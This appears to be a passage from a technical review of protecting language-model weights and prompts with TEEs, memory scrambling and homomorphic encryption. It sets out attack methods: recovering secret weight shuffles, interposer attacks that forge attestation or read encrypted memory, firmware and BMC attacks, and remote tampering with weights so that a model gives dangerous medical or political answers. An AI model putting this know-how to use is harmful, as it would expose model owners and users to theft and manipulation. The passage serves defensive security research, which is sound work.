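Consumer GPUs have no confidential mode, so a developer who wants to run a proprietary model on a customer's device needs some other protection. The TEE in such a device is often too small or slow for a whole language model. Several research groups have therefore tried to keep only the model's sensitive parts in the TEE and run the rest on the ordinary GPU.

*SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) puts the attention and feed-forward calculations and any fine-tuning layers inside an SGX enclave, the protected area that SGX creates for a program. Simpler operations, such as additions and activation functions, run on the GPU. The paper is inconsistent about where the large matrix multiplications run. According to the summary, they run on the GPU in encrypted form, but the table of components places most of them in the enclave.

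They tested a version of Llama 2 cut down to four layers. It produced 17.40 tokens per second on the GPU alone, 1.81 in the enclave alone and 8.44 with the work divided between them. Their only security test was to train an imitation of the model from its answers. The imitation was worse when the defence was used, probably because the defence also altered the answers slightly. Where the layers run makes no difference to an attacker who sees only the answers. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well the defence works against an attacker who controls the device.

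Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, did consider that attacker, and broke a common version of this approach. In systems like TransLinkGuard, the developer shuffles the rows of a weight matrix $W$ in a secret order and gives the GPU only the shuffled matrix $W'$. For each calculation, the TEE takes the activations $a$, adds random noise $m$, and applies the matching shuffle $\rho$. The GPU multiplies the result by $W'$, which undoes the shuffle:

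$$(a + m)\,\rho\, W' = aW + mW.$$

The TEE subtracts $mW$ and has the right answer, while the GPU has seen neither $a$ nor $W$.

The difficulty is that computing $mW$ takes as much work as computing $aW$, which is the work the TEE wanted to avoid. For LLaMA-3 8B this took 70 milliseconds per layer, or more than two seconds per token. A designer can save this time by preparing perhaps ten noise vectors, $n_1$ to $n_{10}$, and their products with $W$ in advance. The TEE then makes each new mask by mixing them in random proportions:

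$$m = \alpha_1 n_1 + \alpha_2 n_2 + \dots + \alpha_{10} n_{10}.$$

This takes only 0.23 milliseconds per layer, and every mask looks new. But each one is a mixture of the same ten vectors. The activations here have 14,336 numbers, so truly random noise could vary in 14,336 independent directions, while this noise varies in only ten. Once attackers have seen enough masks to work out those directions, they can build a filter $C$ that removes them from any message:

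$$(a + m)\,\rho\, C = a\,\rho\, C.$$

The noise disappears, and what remains of the activations reveals the shuffle. An attacker who controls the device can also choose what the TEE masks, which makes it easy to remove the noise and recover the shuffle. The mistake resembles reusing a message number in AES-GCM, where two messages encrypted with the same mask reveal information about each other.

On a single processor thread, recovering one layer's secret shuffle took about 6.2 minutes for LLaMA-3 8B and 101 minutes for a model with 405 billion weights. At that rate, all 32 layers of the smaller model would take a little over three hours. The rebuilt model scored the same as the original on school mathematics problems. It ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version, because it no longer used the TEE.

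Saini and colleagues ran the attack on their own simulation of the protocol. They argue that real systems of this type must prepare noise in advance to be fast enough for language models, but their argument does not prove that every such system does so.

The same flaw defeats a defence against tampering. Soter and TSQP, two other research systems, mix test inputs with known answers into the work they send to the GPU. The TEE detects tampering if the GPU returns a wrong answer to a test. When the tests all come from ten fixed vectors, an attacker can collect two batches of traffic and find the directions the batches share. The attacker can then answer the tests correctly and alter everything else.

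Using more noise vectors only makes the attack slower, and so does mixing a random selection of them each time. Saini and colleagues leave three ways out:

- The TEE can generate completely new noise for every query. In their test, the first token then took 187 seconds instead of 3.61.
- A trusted server can prepare masks and send them to the device, which uses each one once. The device then depends on a network connection.
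- The whole model can run inside a TEE, as it does with a CVM and GPU-CC.

They do not discuss SecureInfer. Nayan and colleagues say that SecureInfer hides data with a one-time pad. This would resist the attack if every pad were truly random and used only once, but they do not explain how the enclave produces the pads.

Even without the attack, partial shielding would be a poor choice in a data centre. SecureInfer reduced the GPU's speed by about half, and the TransLinkGuard-type system reduced it by more than 90%. GPU-CC protects the whole model with a much smaller slowdown, on hardware that supports it.

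### Scrambling the layout of memory

*CloakLM*, a paper from Georgia Tech, describes a lower-overhead defence that needs no special hardware. It leaves the weights unencrypted but makes them hard to reassemble. The defence is meant to stop attackers who can copy raw data from the PCIe link or the GPU's memory but cannot see the server's records of what is stored where.

Serving programs normally store a model's weights in long continuous stretches of memory, roughly in the order of the layers. Someone with a copy of that memory can therefore tell where each layer begins. CloakLM disrupts this in three ways:

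1. It fills idle time on the PCIe link with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it.
2. It loads the layers in random order.
3. It scatters the 2 MB pages that hold the weights across the GPU's memory, and can move them again later. The GPU's address tables keep track of them, so the model runs as before.

CloakLM reduced the share of Llama 3.1 8B's memory stored in continuous stretches from 91% to 2%. The developers also tried to rebuild models from memory dumps by testing different orders of the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. They rebuilt 11 GB of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 MB in that time with it. In a simulated Hermes attack on a small image classifier, CloakLM lowered the copy's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing between its two categories.

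CloakLM did not measurably slow the model once it was running. The extra PCIe traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte, and shuffling the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU.

The memory-dump test is less reassuring than it looks. A 64 MB piece of a model fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ orders, so trying them all could not have worked. A better attacker would look for patterns in the numbers. For example, if the model were a fine-tuned version of a public one, many of its pages might closely resemble pages of the original, which would show where they belong. The developers did not test such an attack. The extra traffic is also only a modest obstacle. It increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, but weights may stay in memory for weeks.

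CloakLM does not protect against a compromised operating system, hypervisor or firmware on the server, or against anyone else who can read the address tables. This group includes a cloud company's administrators, the main attackers that confidential computing is meant to stop. Its developers describe the goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". CloakLM could still supplement GPU-CC, which leaves the weights in HBM unencrypted.

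### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption needs no trusted hardware. The user encrypts the prompt and keeps the key, the server computes on the encrypted prompt, and only the user can decrypt the result.

The schemes used for language models can add and multiply encrypted numbers but cannot directly divide them or compute exponentials, which a model needs in every layer. Programmers replace those functions with polynomials, which use only addition and multiplication. A wider range of inputs requires a longer polynomial. Each multiplication also uses up some of a ciphertext's capacity for further computation, and restoring that capacity takes another slow operation.

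Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, ran a 128-token prompt through Llama-3-8B under fully homomorphic encryption in 366.4 seconds on one H100. An earlier method that they adapted to the same model took 1,651.9 seconds. Without encryption, the GPU would need about 5 milliseconds to read the 16 GB of weights and perhaps 10 to 20 milliseconds for the whole task. Encryption therefore slowed the task by a factor of roughly 20,000 to 40,000, more than the 100 to 10,000 that Forough and colleagues gave.

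Adding GPUs reduces the delay, but not enough. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports running another homomorphic version of the same model 5.56 to 6.34 times faster with eight GPUs. With the same speedup, Fan and colleagues' system would still take about a minute to process a short prompt, not counting the time to write most of the answer.

Homomorphic encryption of this kind also protects only the user. The server holds the weights unencrypted, so the method doesn't protect the developer from weight theft. Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol, but a dishonest server could run a different model without the user knowing. The encryption does keep prompts secret from someone with a probe on the memory bus, because the server never has the key.

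## Can someone with physical access defeat memory encryption?

Someone with physical access can defeat memory encryption on current Intel and AMD servers if they also control the host. In the year to September 2026, research teams published four attacks that place an interposer on the memory bus, the wiring between a processor and its memory modules. The equipment cost between about $50 and $1,000. Some of the attacks read secrets from protected memory. Others let the attacker forge attestation reports, which is worse for the owner of a language model because a key server that accepts a forged report sends the attacker the key that decrypts the weights.

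### What designers gave up to protect more memory

The first version of SGX used a tree of check values to detect altered and outdated data. The tree took up about a quarter more memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that giving up this design on its server chips let Intel raise the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. A CVM has to hold a model's weights while it decrypts them, and under the old limit a 140 GB model would have to pass through in more than 270 pieces.

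Keeping the tree at the new size would have taken a lot of memory and could have slowed reads. For 1 TB of data, the tree would take up about 250 GB. If each node has eight branches and each leaf covers 64 bytes, 512 MB needs eight levels and 1 TB needs twelve, and the processor may have to fetch and check several levels for a single read.

Without the tree, the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext, and old ciphertext still decrypts correctly. Suppose a program repeatedly writes either "yes" or "no" to one memory location. The ciphertexts below are invented and shortened from 16 bytes to two.

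| Write | Value | Ciphertext on the bus | Ciphertext in memory if write 4 is lost | Value the processor reads back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 7C1F | 7C1F | yes |
| 2 | no | 93B4 | 93B4 | no |
| 3 | yes | 7C1F | 7C1F | yes |
| 4 | no | 93B4 | 7C1F | yes |

Someone watching the bus can tell that the first and third values were equal. If they work out once what 7C1F stands for, they can read that location from then on without the encryption key.

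The last row shows an attack on freshness. The program wrote "no", but the write never reached the memory module, so the processor reads the old "yes" and cannot detect that it is stale. Unlike in an ordinary replay attack, the attacker did not need to save an old copy and put it back.

Recognising ciphertexts works only when a memory location has few possible values. Weights are mostly safe from it, because a 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights, which have too many possible combinations to list in advance. Cryptographic software is much more exposed, since it often processes a private key a few bits at a time.

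### Four attacks in a year

| Attack | Protection attacked | Memory | Cost of equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Up to about $1,000 | The key that signs SGX attestation reports |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under €50 | SGX data in plain text; a forged SEV-SNP measurement |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key; signing keys from an AMD CVM |
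| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Control over TDX memory; forged TDX measurements |

DDR4 is the older generation of memory modules, and DDR5 is the one used in current servers. All four attacks combine an interposer with control of the host's software.

In WireTap, a passive attack, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University recorded encrypted traffic on Intel's third-generation Xeon servers and, according to Intel, built a dictionary that matched ciphertexts to their plaintexts. They recovered the key that the quoting enclave uses to sign attestation reports, according to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. With that key, an attacker can pass off any computer as genuine SGX hardware.

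Battering RAM interferes with the memory bus using an interposer that KU Leuven says cost less than 50 euros. The interposer changes the address signals so that two addresses lead to the same memory. The processor checks who may use an address but cannot detect which memory cells it reaches, so an attacker can access protected data through an address they are allowed to use.

That gives them only ciphertext, but they can move it. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, explains that the researchers placed a victim's ciphertext in their own SGX enclave and got the plaintext. This works because SGX on these servers uses one key for all enclaves. SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine its own key, so the team attacked its attestation instead. They recorded the encrypted launch measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and swapped it in while a malicious one was starting. AMD's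 security processor then signed a report that described the malicious machine as the legitimate one.

An earlier attack, BadRAM, created this kind of aliasing in 2024 by making a memory module misreport its size. Wilke writes that BadRAM forged attestation reports on SEV-SNP, while SGX and TDX had defences against it. Intel and AMD then added checks for aliasing at start-up. Battering RAM's board passes those checks by creating its aliases only after start-up.

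The board did not work with DDR5. SecurityWeek reported at the time that the researchers thought a more advanced board might, because nobody had fixed the underlying problem.

### From a watched memory bus to an unprotected chatbot

Chuang and colleagues built the equipment for a bus attack for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They recorded the traffic with an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that captures digital signals. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, and services that relied on TEEs had often argued that bus attacks needed a specialist laboratory.

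The device could watch only one memory channel, and Intel requires at least eight modules, with 16 channels, before SGX or TDX will run. Because the researchers controlled the host, they could work out which addresses belonged to that channel and have the operating system place the data they wanted there. They also forced the processor to fetch data from memory instead of its internal caches, and paused the protected program at chosen moments.

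Their main target was Intel's provisioning certification enclave, a protected program that vouches for the quoting enclave. Both SGX and TDX depend on it. It signs with ECDSA, the elliptic-curve scheme described earlier. To sign a message with hash $h$, the signer picks a secret random number $k$, computes a value $r$ from it, and publishes $r$ together with

$$s = k^{-1}(h + r d) \bmod n,$$

where $d$ is the private key and $n$ is a fixed public number. Anyone who learns $k$ can rearrange this to get the private key:

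$$d = r^{-1}(s k - h) \bmod n.$$

The signing program works through $k$ a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to pick one entry from a precomputed table. Because the memory encryption is deterministic, the ciphertexts reveal which entry it picked, and therefore the bits. The researchers recovered the whole key by observing only one signature. Programmers often write such code to take the same time whatever the key is, which prevents timing attacks but does not prevent this attack.

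The stolen key belonged to a fully updated machine that Intel's attestation system rated as trustworthy. From there, the route to a language model was short:

1. The attacker creates a new attestation key and signs it with the stolen one, so it appears to come from a genuine quoting enclave.
2. The attacker uses the new key to sign a TDX report for a CVM that does not exist, with whatever measurements the verifier expects.
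3. The attacker gets a genuine GPU report from a different computer and presents it as their own.
4. The verifier accepts both reports, and users connect to an ordinary, unprotected server.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running containers in TDX. They ran a language model front end and a hosting tool for Jupyter notebooks without a TEE, and both passed Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation. An operator who did this to real users could read every prompt.

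The attack did not require breaking the GPU. The GPU's report was accurate, but it described a GPU in another machine, and the software that should pair a GPU with its CVM was running outside any protection. An attacker could probably use one genuine GPU this way to pass off many unprotected servers as protected. If a developer relied on the same evidence to release model weights, the operator would receive the decryption key and could copy the model.

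The AMD result was narrower. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL running inside a CVM, but they do not report stealing AMD's own attestation key. An attacker with a server's signing key may still be able to carry out the relay attacks on attested TLS that Sardar and colleagues found. On Zen 5 processors, AMD added ciphertext hiding, which prevents the host's software from reading a CVM's encrypted memory but has no effect on an interposer, because an interposer reads the bus directly.

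Protecting Intel's attestation programs would not have been enough either. The researchers also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep its contracts private. They took a private key straight from the network's own enclave and used it to obtain the master key that all its machines share.

### DDRop and the missing writes

TEE.fail could read data stored in DDR5 systems but not alter it. It also slowed the memory down to suit its old equipment, and an observant customer might notice the slowdown. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) removed both limitations with a small board of switches that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The parts cost $159 per set in a batch of ten. That excludes labour and research, but the researchers have published their designs, so others can skip most of the research.

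DDR5's command format makes Battering RAM's address trick impractical. DDRop instead corrupts a write command so that the memory module rejects it, then blocks the error signal that would have alerted the processor. The old data stay in place, as in the last row of the toy table. The attacker needs physical access only once, to install the board, and does everything else from software.

On Intel TDX, the researchers dropped writes to take over the page tables, which determine where in physical memory each CVM's data are. The host must not control these tables, so Intel's trusted firmware manages them and keeps them encrypted. When the firmware adds a page to a table, it first fills the page with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the page keeps data that the attacker prepared earlier. The processor treats that data as valid entries, which lets the attacker's own CVM reach any address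 in the server's memory. The researchers report that this step works every time.

The attacker's next options depend on how the operator has configured TDX. The 28-bit check code described earlier is part of an optional mode called cryptographic integrity, and the default mode, logical integrity, does not use it.

| Result on TDX | Default mode | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Read another CVM's memory in plain text | Yes | No |
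| Switch another CVM into debug mode | Yes | No |
| Forge the launch measurement of the attacker's own CVM | Yes | Yes |

The first two results go together. The attacker overwrites part of the victim's control data, including the setting that forbids debugging. The victim's data use a different key, so whatever the attacker writes decrypts to random noise, which gives each attempt a 50% chance of turning debugging on. At least one of five attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. The host can then copy out the victim's memory in plain text and restore the original control data, and the victim's attestation reports look normal throughout. With cryptographic integrity, the check code would catch data written under the wrong key.

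It does not catch the forged measurement, because the attacker tampers only with their own CVM and the key is the right one. They start a CVM that contains a backdoor and replace its launch measurement with that of the approved software. Intel's firmware then produces a valid report containing the false measurement.

This may be the worst of the four attacks for the owner of a language model. The processor is genuine and its firmware is up to date, and the attacker has not stolen a key that Intel could revoke. The CVM can also have a real GPU in confidential mode, which would encrypt its traffic correctly but share its keys with the attacker's software.

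The published DDRop results are much weaker for AMD than for Intel. De Meulemeester and colleagues say DDRop can interfere with protected virtual machines on SEV-SNP and make them continue with old data. The attack relies on commands that a hypervisor normally uses to move protected memory, so it does not need a bug in the victim's software. But the researchers describe forged attestation only for TDX, and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* calls the effect on SEV-SNP "more limited". AMD's encryption is no stronger than Intel's, since SEV-SNP also lacks freshness. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas Battering RAM had already forged a measurement on SEV-SNP with DDR4.

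### Is it fair to exclude physical attacks?

Intel and AMD said that DDRop, like the earlier attacks, falls outside their threat models. They have a reasonable case. They published the exclusion before these attacks appeared, and guaranteeing freshness for a terabyte of memory would impose substantial overhead on every customer, including the many who worry mainly about hackers and careless administrators. Both companies also assume that the server is in a guarded data centre, where few people can open a rack.

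AMD sometimes fixes attacks that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack on the security processor and lists firmware updates against it from December 2025. The bus attacks are harder to fix because the weakness is in the encryption circuits. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them it cannot change these circuits with a microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor after sale.

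The researchers object that many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that TEEs appeal to customers because they separate the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. If security depends on the operator's guards, the customer is again trusting the operator, this time to control physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians, contractors, tampered deliveries and legal orders as ways for an attacker to get that access.

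Who is right depends a lot on where the server is.

**At a large cloud company**, the exclusion works fairly well against individual employees. The person replacing a memory module usually has no administrator rights over the host, and the administrator may be in another country. An attacker would also need the victim's CVM to run on the machine with the interposer. The company as a whole faces none of these obstacles, since it decides where each job runs and employs everyone involved. Customers who fear the company, or a government that can give it orders, are therefore poorly protected. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* notes that European governments see confidential computing as a key technology for "sovereign" clouds, where legal orders from abroad are a major concern.

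Guards at a large cloud also can't prevent the theft of an attestation key elsewhere. A TEE.fail attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and forge reports that seem to describe a protected machine. To use these reports against a customer, the attacker still has to redirect the customer's connection, which is easier if the customer checks only the attestation report and not the server's ordinary identity.

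At a small company that rents out a few GPU servers, one owner may hold both the administrator password and the key to the server room. Physical security then offers no protection, because the person who controls access is the most likely attacker. The same is true of networks that accept any machine with a valid attestation report, wherever it is. Chuang and colleagues attacked one of these, BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks for the Ethereum blockchain. A dishonest operator could see users' pending trades and profit by trading ahead of them. A $159 board costs very little compared with an AI server, so the price no longer deters attackers.

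**A seized server.** If police or soldiers unplug a server and take it away, the loss of power destroys the processor's memory encryption keys and the contents of HBM, and leaves ciphertext in the memory modules. None of the four attacks changes that, because in an ordinary server nobody can fit an interposer under a memory module without first cutting the power. The attacks work only on what the machine runs afterwards.

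The secrets behind its attestation key survive, however. If the new holders restart the server with an interposer, and the model owner's key server still approves the machine, they could then obtain the weights. Secret cooperation is more dangerous than seizure. An agency could have the operator fit the interposer during routine maintenance and return the server to service, and the customer would see only a restart.

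### Checking which machine it is

The quickest remedy is for the key server to refuse any processor whose certificate or chip ID is not on a list of approved machines. This stops most attacks that start with a server on the attacker's own premises. A key stolen from an unlisted server can be used only to forge reports that identify that server, and a measurement forged with DDRop still comes from an identifiable machine. Apple already keeps such a list for the servers it uses in Google's data centres.

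Someone, usually the operator, has to compile the list. An entry shows only that the machine was acceptable when someone added it. The list does not reveal an interposer that a supplier hid before delivery or that a technician fits later. If a machine goes missing, the owner has to remove it from the list before anyone can use it to request a key.

Proof of location is less restrictive, because it accepts any machine in an approved data centre. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure customers that a CVM is running in such a data centre. The method ties the processor's report to a second security chip on the same machine, a TPM, which the cloud company has certified as its own. The customer must trust the company to certify honestly, but doesn't have to trust it with the data. Chuang and colleagues observe that several blockchain services moved towards location checks or lists of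 approved processors after TEE.fail.

A verifier could also measure how long the server takes to answer. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a server that answers within one millisecond, round trip, is at most 100 km away. That may establish which country the machine is in, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a data centre from a rented garage in the same city. Someone with a stolen key could even answer from a computer near the verifier.

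For customers of a large cloud, these checks restore the condition that Intel and AMD assumed. They do little for customers of the small GPU host, because the attacker's machine is the approved one and is where it should be.

### Sealing the server

A tamper-responding enclosure is meant to protect a machine from people who have physical access to it. Sensors or a fine mesh of wires surround the electronics, and the device erases its keys if someone cuts or opens the casing. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. Banks already keep keys in small devices of this kind, called hardware security modules.

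Applying this to an AI server is difficult. An eight-GPU machine produces more than 10 kilowatts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or coolant through without leaving an opening for a probe. Memory modules and disks fail, and every repair would erase the keys and require an inspection before the server could return to service. Vibration and temperature changes also must not trigger the sensors, or false alarms will keep interrupting the service. These problems look more manageable for a facility that runs a few fixed models, like the one RAND proposes, than for a cloud that repairs thousands of servers.

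The remote customer also needs evidence that the enclosure exists and is intact. If the only evidence is the operator's word, the customer still has to trust the operator. The enclosure would need its own signing key, the attestation report would have to cover it, and a trusted party would have to inspect the server before sealing it.

AMD is building tamper protection into some of its chips, but not its server processors. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes the Versal TR family, adaptive chips for uses such as defence and industrial equipment. AMD bonds a shield, a second piece of silicon with sensors, to the back of the main one, and the chip will not start if someone tampers with the shield or removes it. AMD expects to ship samples in the second half of 2027 and says that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof. A similar shield on a server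 processor would protect against probing of the silicon but not against an interposer on the wires to the memory modules.

### Changing the encryption

A lasting solution has to stop an attacker on the memory bus from recognising repeated data and from passing off old data as new, but some designs do only one of these.

| Change to memory encryption | Hides repeated values | Detects old data | Main cost |
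|---|---|---|---|
| Check code stored beside the data | No | No, because the old code matches the old data | A little memory |
| New number for every write, stored in memory | Yes, against a listener | No, because an attacker can restore the old number too | More memory and more accesses |
| New numbers and a tree whose root stays in the processor | Yes | Yes | About a quarter more memory, and slower access |
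| Encrypted link to the memory module, with running counts | Yes, on the bus | Yes, on the bus | New modules with their own keys and circuits |

The defense in the second row would have stopped WireTap and TEE.fail but not DDRop. The encrypted link would work much like AES-GCM between a CVM and a GPU, where a lost message throws off the message count and causes an error. It would not need the tree, but the processor would have to authenticate each memory module, and an attacker might then target the wiring inside the module.

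Designers could also keep a tree for the most sensitive data only. Page tables need about eight bytes for every 4,096 bytes of memory, or roughly 2 GB per terabyte. A tree covering page tables, the CVMs' control data and Intel's attestation programs would block the methods TEE.fail and DDRop used to forge reports, with a small fraction of a full tree's overhead. An eavesdropper could still take keys from ordinary programs inside a CVM, as TEE.fail did with OpenSSL on an AMD processor, so this would protect attestation better than users' data.

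All of these changes need new processors, and some also need new memory modules. Chuang and colleagues expect bus attacks to remain practical for the foreseeable future. Meanwhile, operators of TDX servers can turn on cryptographic integrity, which blocks DDRop's attacks on other customers' CVMs but not its forged measurements.

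## Can the firmware and the chips themselves be trusted?

The attacks on the memory bus all require someone to open the server. Firmware can give an attacker similar power without opening the server, because it runs before the operating system and sets up the hardware that later protections depend on. TEE designers treat some of this firmware as hostile and have to trust the rest.

### Which layers a TEE trusts

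When an AMD server starts, a small security processor inside the main chip runs first, using firmware that AMD has signed. It sets up the memory and wakes the main processor cores. The cores then run the motherboard firmware (UEFI), which prepares the other devices and loads the operating system. The baseboard management controller (BMC), which operators use for remote management, starts before all of this, when the server is plugged in.

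| Layer | Usual supplier | Status for a CVM with GPU-CC | What supports this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motherboard firmware | Board maker or cloud company | Hostile | The processor's security firmware checks its settings |
| Management controller | Server maker | Hostile | It has no access to private memory |
| Network card with its own processor | Card maker | Hostile, unless the CVM admits it | It has no access to private memory |
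| The processor's security firmware | AMD or Intel | Trusted | A signature, and a version number in the attestation report |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA | Trusted | A signature, and measurements in the GPU's report |
| Fused keys and the circuits themselves | Chipmaker and its factories | Trusted | Almost nothing that a remote customer can check |

Cloud companies often design their own motherboards, so the motherboard firmware may come from the party the customer does not trust. Some boards accept only firmware signed by the board maker, but this does not protect against the maker.

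### Fabricked: the writes that never arrive

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed what can happen when hostile motherboard firmware skips part of the processor's setup. AMD's server processors consist of several smaller chips, and an internal network called Infinity Fabric carries each request to memory or to a device. The security processor sets the routing rules for memory and locks them. The motherboard firmware sets the rules for devices, and should then have the security processor lock those too.

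The ETH Zurich researchers altered the firmware on their own server so that it never made this request. The security processor did not check whether the request had been made, so the host could still change the device rules after the operating system had loaded. The researchers found that when the security processor writes to memory, the fabric applies the device rules first. If a device rule covers the same addresses but has no valid destination, the writes are lost. Changing the device rules should otherwise be harmless, because SEV-SNP keeps nothing important on devices.

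The most important writes set up the reverse map table, which records who may use each 4 KB page of memory. The table is in ordinary memory, and its own entries protect it.

1. Before SEV-SNP starts, the host fills the table's memory with entries that allow the host to write there.
2. The host redirects the table's addresses to a device that does not exist.
3. The security processor turns SEV-SNP on and writes the secure entries, which never arrive. It reports success.
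4. The host restores the normal routing and can now rewrite the table whenever it likes.

DDRop also works by dropping memory writes, but it needs a circuit board on the memory bus. Fabricked needs only control of the motherboard firmware and the hypervisor, which the operator already has.

Schlüter and colleagues used this to switch a CVM into debug mode and read its memory. They overwrote the encrypted debug setting until it changed, as in DDRop. In 1,006 trials, the attack took 1.97 attempts on average and 1.59 milliseconds. The CVM had already passed attestation and could not detect the change.

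They also forged reports by swapping encrypted launch measurements, as in Battering RAM, and this worked every time.

Either result would let an attacker steal a language model, by reading the weights in debug mode as they load or by using a forged report to obtain the key that decrypts them.

AMD scored the flaw at 5.9 out of 10, which seems low. The score includes damage to integrity but not to confidentiality, although the researchers could read memory. It is also lower because the attacker needs administrator rights, even though the administrator is the main attacker in confidential computing.

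### How a customer can check for the fix

The researchers told AMD about the flaw in August 2025. AMD released fixed firmware that November and December, and made the flaw public in April 2026 in *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026). Server makers have to pass the fix on as a motherboard firmware update, and the operator has to install it.

| EPYC series | Generation | Fix released | Lowest safe SNP version in the attestation report |
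|---|---|---|---|
| 7003 | Zen 3 | 2 December 2025 | 0x1D, with mitigation bit 4 |
| 8004 and 9004 | Zen 4 | 15 December 2025 | 0x1C |
| 9005 | Zen 5 | 26 November 2025 | 0x5 |

Schlüter and colleagues tested only a Zen 5 processor, and AMD's summary mentions only "some Zen 5-based products". But AMD also lists fixes for the two older generations, so customers should require the fixes on all three.

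The customer's verifier has to reject any report with a firmware version below the one in the table. This check works against Fabricked because the attack forges only the measurement of the CVM's software. The processor still signs the report with a key that depends on its firmware version, and AMD's certificate for that key includes that version.

This check fails if an attacker has the secret from which the processor computes its signing keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting that secret from EPYC Milan, the 7003 series, with software alone. An attacker with the secret could compute the signing key for any firmware version, including a patched one. An attestation report from a 7003 processor may therefore not prove that its firmware is up to date, and a cautious model owner would not release weights to processors of that generation.

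The missing check was half of the problem, and the order in which the fabric applies its rules was the other half. Schlüter and colleagues could not tell whether this order was a hardware fault. Members of the same group then found a related attack, *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026). They changed the addresses of devices inside the processor, such as the one that manages power, and made the security processor write values that the attacker had chosen. They reported the attack in September 2025, and AMD accepted that it fell within SEV-SNP's threat model. AMD (2026) published the fixes in May, a month after the Fabricked bulletin, so a customer who set a minimum version for Fabricked and never raised it could miss them.

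Intel also distrusts the motherboard firmware and uses its own signed code to check the settings. Schlüter and colleagues could not test that code because Intel does not document it. They cite a review by Google's Project Zero that found no weakness of this kind but also complained about the lack of documentation. The lack of a known attack like Fabricked on Intel is therefore only weak evidence that Intel's checks are better.

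The attack requires altered motherboard firmware, so Apple's policy of also attesting the host's firmware would probably have helped. Most customers have no such check.

### The computer that manages the server

Operators use the BMC to remotely switch a server on, view its screen and install firmware. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) explains that a single login can control the keyboard, the boot disk and the power. Some BMCs can also read and write the host's memory directly, without the operating system detecting it. In 2019, researchers used this memory access to read encryption keys from a locked HPE server.

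Malicious firmware on a BMC is hard to remove because the BMC has its own flash chip, so the firmware stays in place when the operating system is reinstalled or the disks are replaced. iLOBleed, an implant researchers found on HPE controllers in 2021, survived updates by faking their installation. Persistent implants are a particular problem for AI clouds that rent out whole machines, since one customer could leave an implant on a machine that the next will use. Binarly, a firmware security company, found two flaws in Supermicro's controllers that allow such implants, and warns that one customer could use an implant to steal from another.

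Moore scanned the public internet and found 40,634 devices that answered IPMI, the standard management protocol. Of these, 59.4% gave anyone who asked a password hash, which an attacker can try to crack offline. Another test found 697 devices that accepted a session without a password. The scan covered all kinds of servers, so it does not show how many AI servers are exposed. A well-run data centre keeps its BMCs on a separate network.

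The firmware in baseboard management controllers (BMCs) has many flaws. Moore, who runs runZero, a company that sells software for finding such devices, used language models to search the firmware of 40 vendors. He confirmed 123 findings, using 38 billion tokens in a month. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists Dell, HPE and Supermicro among the affected makers. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits. Supermicro credits the AI cloud company CoreWeave with finding another flaw, though an attacker needs administrator rights on the BMC to exploit it.

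Confidential computing should protect fairly well against a hostile BMC, which has no access to a CVM's private memory. But a BMC can install altered motherboard firmware and boot an operating system of the attacker's choice, and Fabricked requires no other access on a server without AMD's fix.

### What Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration, made with NVIDIA, of what an attacker in this position could do to a language model. Garland (2026) presents it in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* as a way to affect a model's reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it.

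Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a CNN report, describes how researchers remotely altered a model's weights, which greatly increased the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In a second result, a model on a tampered server told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it.

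The attacker needed network access to the BMC or to a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor. Certain security settings also had to be off. From the DPU, the attacker could read and change the server's memory by direct memory access.

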